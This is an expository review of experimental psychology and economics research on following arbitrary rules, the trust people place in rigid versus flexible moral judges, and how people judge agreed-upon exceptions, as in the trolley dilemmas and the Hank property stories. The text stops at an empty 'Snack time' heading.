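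The first experiment used a single traffic light that turned green after 12 seconds. Participants were alone and anonymous, and typically earned $0.35 for following the rule and $0.85 for breaking it. Of 4,970 people, 70% followed it. Another 2,762 first had to work out what they would earn either way, and 58% of them still followed it. The calculation may have alerted some people to a cost they hadn't noticed, or it may have led participants to think that money was the point. The rate was similar (60%) when a cross above a grey waiting area replaced the traffic light, and when the task was moved to a university laboratory in Nottingham.

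The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports a 2021 run in which only 25% of participants followed the rule, far below the usual rate. The researchers discount it because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Those with experience followed the rule less often (15%) than those without (32%), but even 32% is unusually low. Bad data is the most likely explanation, since later studies on other survey sites again found rates above 50%, but these rates still depend on who takes part.

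### Following the rule whatever others do

People who are alone can still wonder what others would do or think. In the second experiment, Gächter and colleagues paid 99 spectators to guess how most people would rate following the rule and breaking it. Nearly 80% expected others to call following it very appropriate, and 90% expected them to call breaking it inappropriate. Another 95 spectators guessed how many participants had followed the rule, and their median guess was 60%, close to the true figure. Even a rule with no visible purpose led people to think that others followed it and approved of following it.

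The researchers used the strategy method, in which participants say in advance what they would do in each of several situations, to find people who would follow the rule regardless of what others thought or did. Some participants chose whether to follow the rule if 0–20% of other workers disapproved of breaking it, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 81–100%. Others made the same five choices based on the share of workers who followed the rule. One situation matched what an earlier study had found, and the participant's choice for that situation determined their pay. An unconditional follower chose to follow the rule in all five situations.

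| Choices across the five situations | When the share who disapproved varied | When the share who followed varied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always followed the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Followed it once the share was high enough | 30% | 31% |
| Never followed it | 29% | 34% |
| Other patterns | 22% | 15% |

Including similar participants from the fourth experiment raises the share of unconditional followers to 22% and 23%. Gächter and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum for the share of people who respect the rule, since someone whose choice depends on others may respect it too.

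Careless answers probably don't explain these figures. Of the 32 ways to answer five yes-or-no questions, only 6 fit the top three rows of the table, so random answers would land in the bottom row about four times out of five. Even if everyone in that row (22% of the sample) was guessing, guessers would make up about 27% of the sample and add less than one percentage point to the share of unconditional followers. People who gave the same answer five times to finish quickly are harder to rule out.

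A bigger problem is that each participant answered only one set of questions. Someone who would follow the rule even if hardly anybody else did might do so because they expect others to disapprove of breaking it. The figures therefore don't show that a fifth of people would follow the rule if others neither followed it nor cared about it.

### Watching others break the rule

In the third experiment, the people who had done the traffic-light task did it twice more. In the second round, most of them saw one to six other circles on the screen, replaying earlier participants' moves. Among those who did this round alone, 77% followed the rule. Seeing only rule-followers made no significant difference. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered the share who followed the rule by about 8 percentage points. When all six peers broke the rule, 55% of participants still followed it.

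The effect depended on the proportion of rule-breakers, not their number. It lasted into the third round, when participants were alone again. Those who had seen everyone break the rule were about 12 points more likely to break it than those who had seen nobody do so.

Engel (2021), in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, studied whether such effects depend on how much a rule demands. His 178 participants, recruited in Bonn, could earn money by moving up to 48 sliders on a screen. Arbitrary rules set the limit at 5, 11, 23, 32 or 41 sliders. For each rule, participants committed in advance to the maximum they would move, first alone and then as members of a group of six. In the group, they chose a maximum for every possible number of rule-breakers among the other five.

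When nobody else broke the rule, 66% of people obeyed the limit of 41 sliders and 44% obeyed the stricter limit of 5. People therefore weighed the rule against its cost, but the stricter limit cost six times as much to obey and reduced the share who obeyed by only a third.

Each additional rule-breaker in the group made a participant about 2 percentage points more likely to break the rule. But even when all the others broke it, participants did so only about as often as when they had decided alone. Engel's results suggest that people follow a rule more often when they see others follow it, and no less often than they would alone when they see others break it. Gächter and colleagues found instead that seeing others break the rule reduced compliance, while seeing them follow it barely raised it.

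Repetition may explain part of the disagreement. Engel's participants always decided alone first. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, people who did the task alone twice followed the rule more often the second time. Among those who had answered the questions about earnings, the rate rose from 50% to 63%. A similar rise among Engel's participants could have hidden a drop caused by bad examples. Gächter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people all in their second round, so their estimate is more reliable.

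Engel also used vignettes to ask whether people would break familiar rules if they noticed others doing so. Other people's violations had the strongest effect on speeding, a weaker effect on tax evasion, and none on littering. How readily rule-breaking spreads in a laboratory task may therefore poorly predict how easily violations of a particular law spread.

### Adding a victim and a penalty

The fourth experiment by Gächter and colleagues gave people more conventional reasons to follow the rule. In one condition, breaking it canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two other conditions kept this consequence and added a 10% or 90% chance that the computer would catch a rule-breaker and take all their earnings from the task. Separate groups answered strategy-method questions about each condition.

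| Reasons to follow the rule | Followed it | Unconditional followers |
|---|---:|---:|
| No donation or penalty | 55% | 27% |
| Donation | 61% | 39% |
| Donation and 10% chance of a penalty | 62% | 41% |
| Donation and 90% chance of a penalty | 78% | 57% |

If breaking the rule earns $0.85 and following it earns $0.35, a rule-breaker still averages about $0.77 under the weak penalty, a 10% risk of losing everything. Under the strong penalty, a 90% risk, the average is less than $0.09. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have ignored the weak penalty and obeyed under the strong one. The weak penalty did make almost no difference, but 22% of people broke the rule under the strong one. Some may have gambled on escaping the penalty, and about 6% of those who answered the strategy-method questions would have broken the rule whatever others did or thought.

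Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations explain most rule-following, because 55% of people followed the rule when they had no other motive to. This conclusion depends on which other motives the researchers chose to add for comparison. Losing $1 is a minor harm to a large charity, and people might respond much more strongly if breaking a rule would injure someone.

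The right-hand column also shows that unconditional followers don't always act from respect for the rule. The donation raised the share of unconditional followers by 12 points, presumably because some people would protect the Red Cross whatever others did. So we can use only the 27% in the top row to estimate respect for the rule itself.

### Who follows arbitrary rules

Differences between people seem fairly stable. Gächter and colleagues cite a study in which the same people did the ball-division task twice, a month apart. The overall rates were 61% and 62%, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times.

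In their own data, age, gender and the "Big Five" personality traits barely predicted who would follow the rule. Patient people and people prone to shame were more likely to follow it. The link with patience is unsurprising, because the task requires waiting. But patience can't be the main reason people follow arbitrary rules, because they follow a rule about putting balls in a bucket at similar rates, and that task requires no waiting.

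In *Taking the chance!*, Cubillos-Pinilla and Emmerling (2022) looked for signs that breaking a rule takes mental effort. Their 133 participants in Munich dragged a ball to one of several colored boxes, and sometimes the rule required a box that lost money. About half tended to break the rule when it paid to do so, and the others tended to follow it even at a loss. Rule-breakers' response times and mouse movements showed more signs of conflict than rule-followers' did. Rule-breakers also showed more conflict when they broke the rule than when they followed it, and this conflict arose mostly while they were planning the move.

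Cubillos-Pinilla and Emmerling explain this with a model in which people keep a plan to follow the rule ready and must suppress it to break the rule. The difference between the two groups has a simpler explanation, because people who always follow the rule can ignore the values of the boxes, while rule-breakers have to compare them. This doesn't explain why breaking the rule was harder for rule-breakers than following it, since they presumably compared the values either way. In earlier experiments that the researchers cite, people took longer to give a response when it was labeled a rule "violation" than when it had a neutral label. This suggests that many people feel some pull from a rule even as they break it.

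The researchers also thought that extroversion, disagreeableness, impulsiveness and a taste for risk play a role. The first two belong to the Big Five personality traits, which hardly mattered in Gächter and colleagues' much larger sample, so these links need more evidence.

Following a pointless rule also predicts some behavior that affects other people. After the traffic-light task, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov put participants into groups of four to play ten rounds of a public goods game. Without telling them, the researchers grouped those who had waited longest at the lights together, and did the same with those who had waited least. In each round, everyone received 50 tokens and could put some into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each member, so the group received two tokens in total while the contributor lost half of one. Both kinds of group started by contributing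 58% of their tokens. By the last round, the groups of rule-followers contributed 64% and the groups of rule-breakers 29%.

When the researchers mixed people at random, how long a person had waited did not predict how much they contributed. Rule-followers therefore don't seem to be more generous in general. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do, so rule-breakers in the group can cause them to stop cooperating. The pattern fits this explanation, but it comes from only nine groups of each kind.

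The ball-division task produced more direct evidence about generosity. In the Netherlands and the United States, people who put more balls in the blue bucket also gave more money to a stranger (correlations of .42 and .51), but in Canada the two were barely related (.06).

### Respect for the rule or a wish to please

Participants may follow these rules to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, as well as Gächter and colleagues, reply that they want to measure sensitivity to the experimenter's demands. A rule is a demand for certain behavior, and most laws and regulations also come from somebody. The rules in these tasks are about as dependent on authority as a rule can be, since they exist only because somebody announced them.

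This reply is fair if the aim is to explain obedience to announced rules. It doesn't show that people respect the rule itself, because they may only want the approval of whoever made it. If that motive is important, people should be less willing to follow a rule from someone whose approval they don't value.

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested something close to this with 977 Americans. Participants saw 20 coins, each worth $0.10, which disappeared one per second until they pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another user of the survey site had. Both statements were true, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT and other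 users beforehand whether they would impose it.

Compliance was 64.3% when the rule came from ChatGPT and 63.9% when it came from a human, although Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would obey the human. Participants also felt less close to ChatGPT than to other users, rating their closeness 3.9 and 5.7 respectively on a scale from 1 to 11. It seems unlikely that so many people gave up more than a dollar to please a chatbot.

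Participants could still have been trying to please the researchers, who ran the experiment in both conditions. Suri and colleagues cite their related experiment, in which compliance also stayed about the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a stranger, or someone who supported the same or the opposing political party. If people mainly wanted to please the experimenter, they should have obeyed the experimenter's rule more often. Online workers might also fear that researchers will reject their work if they disobey, but the students in Nottingham had no such worry and followed the traffic-light rule at about the same rate.

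Participants may instead assume that the rule has a purpose they can't see, such as testing their attention. Gächter and colleagues' questions about earnings address the worry about inattention, but participants can know what a rule costs them without knowing what it is for. Engel's study is more helpful because his participants saw five different limits on the same sliders, so they had little reason to think that any particular limit served a purpose. When deciding alone, they still obeyed in about 44% of cases. Suri and colleagues also found that only 28% of survey users would have imposed the rule about the coins, which suggests that few saw much use in it.

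Belief in a hidden purpose therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the obedience, although some participants may have suspected one. Researchers could test this more directly by telling people that a computer had picked the rule at random and then asking what, if anything, they thought it was for.

### From following rules to judging violations

Researchers have done little to connect this behavior with judgments of permissibility. They usually ask how "socially appropriate" an act is, which is close to asking whether it is permissible, but the answers may reflect only etiquette. They often pay participants for matching other people's answers, so the ratings reflect what participants think others believe.

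Gächter and colleagues asked 490 new participants to rate how appropriate it was to follow the traffic-light rule and to break it, before and after seeing how others behaved. Seeing people break the rule made breaking it seem less inappropriate but didn't change ratings of following it. Rule-breaking may therefore spread partly because seeing others do it makes it look more acceptable.

Suri and colleagues also asked participants how appropriate they themselves thought it was to break the rule about the coins. Those who thought it more appropriate were less likely to have followed the rule, even after the researchers controlled for what participants expected others to do. But participants gave these opinions after making their choice, so some may have been defending it.

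The ball-division task provides the closest thing to a link between rule-following and judgments about a different act. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov asked 88 people in the United States and Canada to rate various ways of dividing $15 with a stranger. Rule-followers and rule-breakers agreed that a roughly equal split was most appropriate, but rule-breakers were more lenient towards someone who kept most or all of the money. The researchers suggest that rule-breakers were excusing their own selfishness.

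None of these ratings concerned a justified exception. A person who waits at an imaginary red light might still let the diabetic customer go to the front of the line. Researchers could test whether people who follow arbitrary rules accept fewer exceptions by giving the same participants both the traffic-light task and the deli vignettes.

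## Trust in rigid and flexible people, from the 2010s

Someone who waits at an imaginary red light loses money and gets nothing in return. In ordinary life, though, people choose their friends, business partners and leaders, and they may prefer those who stick to rules. If so, refusing to make exceptions could benefit a person even when an exception would do more good.

Suppose Nina is choosing a business partner who will make her ten promises, each worth $10 to her if he keeps it. Breaking the tenth would save a stranger $150 but cost Nina $100. A rigid partner keeps all ten promises, so Nina gains $100. A flexible partner keeps nine and breaks the tenth, which does more good in total ($90 − $100 + $150 = $140) but leaves Nina $10 worse off than if she had no partner. If she can tell the two apart, she will choose the rigid one.

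*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the biological idea of partner choice to explain why people's first reaction to a moral dilemma often follows a rule against harming others, even when breaking the rule would save more lives. Evolution may have favored people with such reactions because they found more partners to cooperate with. Experiments can test whether people today trust someone more for sticking to the rule, but not whether the reaction evolved for this reason.

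### The footbridge and the trust game

Everett and his colleagues recruited American participants online and had them read about a runaway trolley heading for five workers. Adam can save the workers only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants then read answers supposedly given by other people. One said Adam should push the man because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". Another said he shouldn't, because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences". The 195 participants in the first study rated the person who opposed pushing the man as much more moral and more trustworthy.

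Raters have no money at stake, so the researchers also used a trust game. An investor receives some money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies what the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. In a later version, from Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets's *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023), the investor starts with 10 credits and the experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. If the investor sends all 10, the trustee receives 30. Returning 20 would double the investor's money and leave the trustee with 10, but a trustee who cares only about money will keep all 30.

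In the game that Everett and his colleagues used, participants were always investors and could send up to $0.30. The table shows the average share they sent to each kind of person in five of the studies.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to someone who refused the sacrifice | Sent to someone who accepted it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
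| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

In the real-money version of the footbridge study, each participant played with only one of the two people. This makes it less likely that participants treated them differently just because they thought the researchers expected it.

In the trapdoor dilemma, Adam drops the stranger onto the tracks by flipping a switch, without touching him. The person who refused still received more money, but the gap was about half as large as in the footbridge dilemma. Dislike of physical violence may therefore explain part of the original result.

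In the switch dilemma, Adam can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. The person who refused had no advantage here. The person who would divert the trolley did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another study, with 740 participants, compared this dilemma with the footbridge dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, 70% preferred to play with the person who refused, but in the switch dilemma, 64% preferred the person who would divert the trolley. Everett and his colleagues think preferences differed because pushing the stranger uses his body as a tool, whereas the worker on the other track dies as a side effect.

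### When making the exception earns trust

The last row of the table concerns a soldier caught in an enemy trap. His commander, Harry, can't free him, and the enemy will torture him to death. The soldier begs Harry not to leave him to the enemy, and Harry could kill him first. Participants sent more money to a person who said Harry should kill the soldier than to one who said that killing is just wrong. Yet they rated the second person as more moral, so people may admire someone's strictness without wanting to depend on them.

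The researchers then varied what the soldier wanted. Some of the 454 participants read that he asked Harry to kill him, and others that he asked Harry not to. People whose answer matched the soldier's wishes got better ratings and more money, whether they were for or against killing him. The reason they gave made no detectable difference as long as the answer matched. David Pizarro told Newswise that people like those who follow such rules because the rules emphasize respect for others' wishes, not because they are "sticklers for the letter of the law".

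How a person describes making the choice can also matter. In a study with 292 participants, the person who would push the stranger seemed more moral if they said they had found the decision very difficult than if they said they had found it very easy. But participants didn't send this person significantly more money. Admitting to doubts may improve someone's reputation more than it increases others' trust in them.

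### Trusting people who agree

Everett and his colleagues rejected the explanation that participants simply trusted people who agreed with them. About 70% of participants thought it wrong to push the stranger, but the minority who would have pushed him mostly showed no preference for either person. The researchers suggest that this minority had two preferences that canceled out, one for people like themselves and one for people who refuse to kill.

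FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets that "clearly confirmed" the basic finding. But in 2023, Bostyn and his colleagues got a very different result with another dilemma.

In their story, gas is leaking into a room of patients at a military hospital, and a doctor can divert it into a room with one soldier. The researchers wrote 32 versions, varying details such as whether three or ten patients were in danger and whether the gas was deadly or only caused a week of terrible pain. Each of the 930 participants played the trust game with eight supposed partners, four who accepted the sacrifice and four who refused it.

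Participants who accepted the sacrifice sent about 2.7 credits more to partners who also accepted it than to partners who refused. Participants who rejected it sent about 1.5 credits more to partners who refused. Most participants accepted the sacrifice, so partners who accepted it received more money overall. If refusing had earned trust regardless of the participant's own view, the second gap should have been larger than the first.

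The comparison has weaknesses. Participants gave their own answer after each game, so they had already taken a side by the second game, which may have made agreement more important to them. The researchers also excluded 470 of the original 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, although the main results were the same with everyone included.

Bostyn and his colleagues think agreement could also explain the soldier dilemma, because 75% of the participants in that dilemma thought Harry should kill the soldier. Everett and his colleagues had argued that people don't just favor the majority view, saying that participants trusted someone who refused to kill a soldier who wanted to die more than someone who endorsed killing him. But their study actually compared the person who refused with someone who would kill a soldier who had begged to live.

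Agreement doesn't fully explain whom people trust, though. In the original switch study, only 27% of participants would have left the trolley alone, but participants overall sent almost as much money to a person who refused to divert it as to one who would divert it. The evidence supports the narrow claim that people tend to distrust someone who would push a stranger off a footbridge much better than it supports the general claim that people trust those who never make exceptions.

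It is also unclear whether using a person as a tool makes someone less trusted. In the hospital story, Bostyn and his colleagues had the alarm either start the ventilation directly or cause the unsuspecting soldier to start it, and found no effect. This difference was subtler than the one between a footbridge and a switch, so participants may not have noticed it.

### Friends, spouses and leaders

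Someone who always does whatever helps the most people may be a bad friend for a different reason. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) describe Janet, who can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. They also describe Susan, who can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets for people at risk of malaria or on repairing her grandson's car. Neither woman would kill anyone by helping the strangers, but she would neglect a family member.

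Across four studies with 2,086 participants, people preferred a friend or spouse who put family first, but this preference disappeared for a political leader. This makes sense if people think about what they would need from someone in each role. They might worry that a friend would put strangers ahead of them, whereas most citizens are already strangers to their president. For a range of roles, participants also preferred someone who refused to harm one person to save others.

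Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested this with choices that real leaders faced during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, they recruited 24,809 people in 22 countries in late 2020. Participants read what a leader had said about one of five questions, such as whether younger patients should get scarce ventilators first.

Leaders who argued for the greater good on ventilators, lockdowns and compulsory contact tracing averaged 3.35 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.95 for leaders who appealed to rights or duties. The pattern reversed for medicine and protective equipment. Leaders who wanted to send these wherever they would do the most good averaged 4.51, and those who put their own citizens first averaged 3.98.

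Participants also voted for one of two leaders to control a donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. When the leaders had disagreed about ventilators, lockdowns or tracing, the researchers estimated that the one who argued for the greater good had a 21% chance of getting a participant's vote. When they had disagreed about medicine or equipment, the chance was 50%, so arguing for sharing with other countries brought no advantage.

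The voting results are less reliable than the ratings because nearly half the participants failed the comprehension check for the vote, and a second planned analysis fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Still, both measures suggest that people don't always trust whoever refuses to make exceptions. "Everyone has the same right to treatment" and "our own citizens come first" can both serve as rules, but a leader lost trust by setting aside the first and, in the ratings, gained trust by setting aside the second.

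### Predictable people and uncalculating helpers

In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks Molly Crockett whether people like others for following rules or for being trustworthy. He says that someone who weighs outcomes might decide to break a rule when dealing with him. Crockett replies that people can't see inside someone's head, so they infer how trustworthy that person will be from the person's judgments.

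Perhaps people trust rule followers because they are easier to predict. Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The search for predictable moral partners*. Participants in the United States, and members of the Dani people of Papua, saw someone who would sacrifice one person to save five as less predictable and less moral than someone who would refuse. When the researchers made the person willing to sacrifice seem more predictable, participants no longer judged the one who refused to be morally better. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers varied predictability themselves. But predictability can't be enough for trust, since a business partner who always cheats is predictable and still not trustworthy.

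A related explanation is that people distrust those who stop to calculate. Everett and his colleagues cite a mathematical model by Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) in which helping without checking how much one would have to give up can be a stable strategy. A friend who checks this before every favor may help today, but checking suggests that he would refuse if he had to give up more.

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan and colleagues (2016) tested whether people help without checking the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one experiment, participants could find out exactly how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. They were more likely to help without checking if others could see whether they had checked. Other participants trusted these helpers more than those who checked and then helped. This trust was justified,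 because the helpers who hadn't checked returned more money when they later had the chance.

Refusing to sacrifice someone in a trolley dilemma may not be a very reliable sign of trustworthiness. One study had people play both roles in the trust game to measure how much they trusted others and how trustworthy they were. Its title gives the result: *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are*. People can say that killing is wrong without giving anything up, whereas someone who agrees to help without checking what it involves may have to give up a lot. If people learned that strict moral talk doesn't predict honest behavior, they should eventually stop trusting it.

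### From trolleys to everyday exceptions

In the footbridge dilemma, an exception kills an innocent person. If a clerk waives a late fee for a customer whose bus broke down, the customer benefits and the clerk's employer loses a little money. The customer has no obvious reason to trust the clerk less, but the employer might have one. In Nina's case, too, the flexible partner was unattractive because his exception would leave her worse off. Whether people trust someone less for being flexible may therefore depend on who is judging and who expects to lose from the exception.

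*The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that participants associated refusing the sacrifice with warmth and accepting it with competence. Everett and his colleagues suggest that people may look for warmth in a loved one but competence in a lawyer, and that they could sometimes prefer a partner who reasons from outcomes.

These effects can persist when the stakes are lower. In the hospital story, participants who accepted the sacrifice favored like-minded partners by about 2.5 credits when the gas only caused pain, and by about 2.8 when it was deadly. But the pain was excruciating and lasted a week, which is far worse than waiting a few more minutes in line. None of these experiments compared a clerk, manager or friend who bends a minor rule with one who doesn't, so applying their results to such people takes some guesswork.

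Suppose the deli cashier makes the diabetic customer go to the back of the line because rules are rules. One of the two main explanations is that people trust those who share their judgments. Nearly everyone in that study would have let the customer go first, so most people should trust this cashier less. The other is that people trust those who respect the wishes of the people affected, so the answer depends on whether the others in line would have let the customer through. They probably would have, in which case the cashier's strictness protects nobody and gives people a reason to trust him less.

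## Exceptions everyone would agree to, from the late 2010s

The deli cashier could ask the people in line whether they would let the diabetic customer go first, but sometimes asking is impossible. A doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the law presumes that the patient would consent. Levine, Chater and colleagues also give the example of someone who is hungry and knows that a co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk. Whether he may take one seems to depend on what she would say if he could ask her.

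Even if the hungry man would enjoy the granola bar more than its owner would, she could refuse to give it up for nothing but might agree if he promised to replace it tomorrow. He can therefore imagine her answer to work out whether he may take the bar and what he would owe her.

### Agreeing without talking

Misyak and Chater proposed virtual bargaining in 2014 to explain how people coordinate when they can't communicate. On their account, people imagine what they would agree to if they could negotiate, then act on that imagined agreement. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B.

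| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both choose A | 10 | 9 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 11 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Here, both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, so the players can't use this concept alone to decide between them. If they could talk, player 2 would ask for B, but player 1 would be very unlikely to give up 9 points so that player 2 could gain 2. Both can foresee this, so virtual bargaining predicts that both will choose A.

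Adding up benefits also favors A in this game, by 19 points to 12. The two methods would disagree if player 2 got 30 points from B instead of 11. B would then have the larger total (31 against 19), but player 1 would still refuse it. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, would still favor A (10 × 9 = 90, against 1 × 30 = 30).

### A stranger at Hank's door

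To test whether people use virtual bargaining to judge exceptions, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made up a story in which a rich stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbor's property. The ten requests ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and included cutting down a tree and painting over a mural by the neighbor's daughter. The stranger either offered $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, or threatened the life of Hank's son.

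Each of the 360 participants read about one offer or the threat and said whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to carry out each request. Another 100 people estimated the smallest payment that would persuade an owner to allow each kind of damage. Their estimates varied widely, so the researchers assumed that participants had in mind a payment high enough to satisfy about nine owners in ten.

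Participants were more likely to approve when the offer was larger and less likely when the damage was worse. A fixed rule against touching other people's property predicts neither trend. A rule that treats worse damage as a worse violation predicts only the effect of damage, since the size of Hank's reward doesn't change what happens to the house.

However, about 60% of participants rejected all ten requests. This figure apparently excludes the group who read about the threat, most of whom thought Hank could do as the stranger asked. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that these participants may have applied a strict rule or imagined a neighbor whom no payment would satisfy. The smaller offers may have a simpler explanation. With only $100, Hank couldn't pay most neighbors enough to agree to anything, so someone who judged by agreement would also reject nearly every request.

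At least some of these refusals seem to have depended on the offer. The estimated effect of the offer was 0.136 among all participants who read about money, but only 0.073 among the 123 who had approved of at least one request. If the same number of people had refused every request at each offer, the effect should have been smaller in the full sample, because those people would dilute it. It was larger, so presumably fewer people refused every request when the offer was large, which a strict rule can't explain.

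### What Hank owes his neighbor

A theory based on total benefit predicts the same approvals as one based on agreement, because a large offer can outweigh the damage. A theory in which Hank cares mainly about himself and somewhat about his neighbor can also predict them. To distinguish these theories, the researchers asked participants to suppose that Hank had accepted the offer and to say how much he should give the neighbor.

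If only the total matters, Hank can keep everything, since moving money from one person to the other doesn't change the sum. A more sophisticated version of this view assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more, so it favors an even split between two equally wealthy neighbors, whatever the damage. If Hank cares only somewhat about his neighbor, he should make up for the damage but has no reason to share the rest. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argued that in an imagined negotiation, the neighbor might settle for compensation, or might hold out for half because the deal needs his consent.

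Participants' answers clustered around half the money. For offers of $10,000 or more, the other answers closely followed the amount an owner would want for the damage. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many said Hank should hand over all the money.

This fits the researchers' account, but that account allows several outcomes, while the Nash bargaining solution allows only one. Suppose the stranger pays *M*, the damage costs the neighbor *d*, and Hank gives him *s*. Hank gains *M* − *s* and the neighbor gains *s* − *d*, and the product of these gains is largest when *s* = (*M* + *d*)/2. For $1 million and $10,000 of damage, Hank should pay $505,000, which is hard to tell from an even split. But for $1,000 and $500 of damage, he should pay $750, which is more than half the money and more than the damage cost. The researchers didn't test for such in-between amounts.

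They acknowledged that participants might be combining two of the rival theories. The wish to maximize benefit could explain the even splits, and concern for the neighbor could explain the compensation. In a second experiment, Hank reads in the newspaper that a woman called Carol has had her house painted by mistake. Later that day, the stranger offers him $1 million to paint a house chosen at random from the phone book. The house belongs to Steve, whom Hank has never met and has no time to contact. The 163 participants who passed the comprehension checks chose the most morally acceptable thing for Hank to do.

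| What Hank should do | Participants |
|---|---:|
| Accept and give some of the money to Steve | 42% |
| Refuse | 42% |
| Accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | 10% |
| Accept and keep all the money | 4% |
| Accept and donate the money to charity | 2% |
| Accept and give some to Carol only | 0% |

A charity could probably do more good with $1 million than a homeowner could, so people who wanted the greatest total benefit should have chosen the donation. If Hank simply cares about other people, he has as much reason to help Carol as Steve, since both are strangers with freshly painted houses. But only Steve's agreement matters to whether Hank may paint Steve's house.

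The evidence against total benefit is weaker than it looks, because participants who chose the donation had to leave Steve with nothing. Many might have preferred to compensate him and donate the rest, but they weren't given that option.

### A reasonable neighbor

Philosophers disagree about whose agreement counts. In his later work, Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. David Gauthier thought it matters what the actual bargainers want. If people judge exceptions by imagining what an idealized neighbor would agree to, a real neighbor's stubbornness shouldn't affect their judgment.

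The third experiment tested this with a story in which Hank is offered $1 million to paint the house of a neighbor who is away on vacation. Some participants read that the neighbor was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was very unreasonable and would probably refuse even then. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive, so the researchers repeated it with 582. Participants were clearly more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbor was reasonable. The test statistics imply a gap of at most about 30 percentage points, if the two groups were roughly equal in size.

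People therefore seem to consider the particular person affected. This respects the wishes of a neighbor who loves his house as it is, but it also lets someone block a harmless exception just by being difficult.

### Could something simpler explain the answers?

Participants in the third experiment learned from the story whether the neighbor would probably agree, so they didn't have to imagine a negotiation. They only had to think that it is better to paint someone's house if he wouldn't mind. This is still agreement-based reasoning, but it isn't evidence that people work out the terms of a deal in their heads.

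A rule that people must compensate others for damaging their property could explain other results. Under this rule, Hank owes Steve money but owes Carol nothing, and he owes more for a lawn full of bleach than for a blue mailbox. Shavell's participants also judged the renovator who broke his contract more favorably if he paid for the homeowner's losses. But the rule doesn't explain why so many people wanted Hank to hand over half of $1 million, or why the neighbor's attitude mattered.

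The even splits may come from a custom of fairness. Levine, Chater and colleagues note that people in many cultures share windfalls equally, even with strangers they will never meet again. Someone who follows this custom can say "half" without thinking about how hard the neighbor would bargain.

No single one of these explanations covers all the results, but together they cover almost all of them. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that a theory about anger makes many of the same predictions as theirs. On that theory, Hank pays Steve because Steve would otherwise be angry with him, while Carol has no reason to be angry.

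Varying the neighbor's bargaining power would be a better test. If the stranger will accept any house on the street, Hank can go next door if his neighbor asks for too much, so the neighbor should settle for little more than compensation. If the stranger will accept only the neighbor's house, the neighbor can demand much more. People who imagine a negotiation should therefore give the neighbor a larger share in the second case, while those who follow a rule about compensation or equal sharing should give him the same in both.

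### Too many people to bargain with

Hank has only one neighbor to think about, but cutting a line or breaking a company's rules can affect dozens of people. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suspect that nobody can imagine a negotiation on that scale, and suggest universalization as a shortcut, which means asking whether things would still be fine if everyone in the same situation felt free to do the same. If so, the person is claiming only a privilege that the others could also have, so the others would probably agree.

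Some of the same researchers had studied universalization in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, published in *PNAS* in 2020. They found that many people use it without prompting to make moral judgments in cases where no rule exists. Universalization also explains why an exception to a rule can seem wrong even if it does no harm by itself. One driver who uses the empty shoulder of a highway in a traffic jam delays nobody. But if every driver did so, the shoulder would fill up and emergency vehicles couldn't get through. A driver taking a woman in labor to the hospital could still be an exception, because so few drivers are in that position.

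The answer depends on how people describe the situation, though. The shoulder fills up if "everyone in the same situation" means everyone who is late, but stays nearly empty if it means everyone with a passenger in labor. People must decide which details matter before they can universalize, and they may choose the description that supports the answer they already prefer. The deli participants' ratings linked universalization to approval, but they can't rule out that people chose descriptions this way.

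### Snack time

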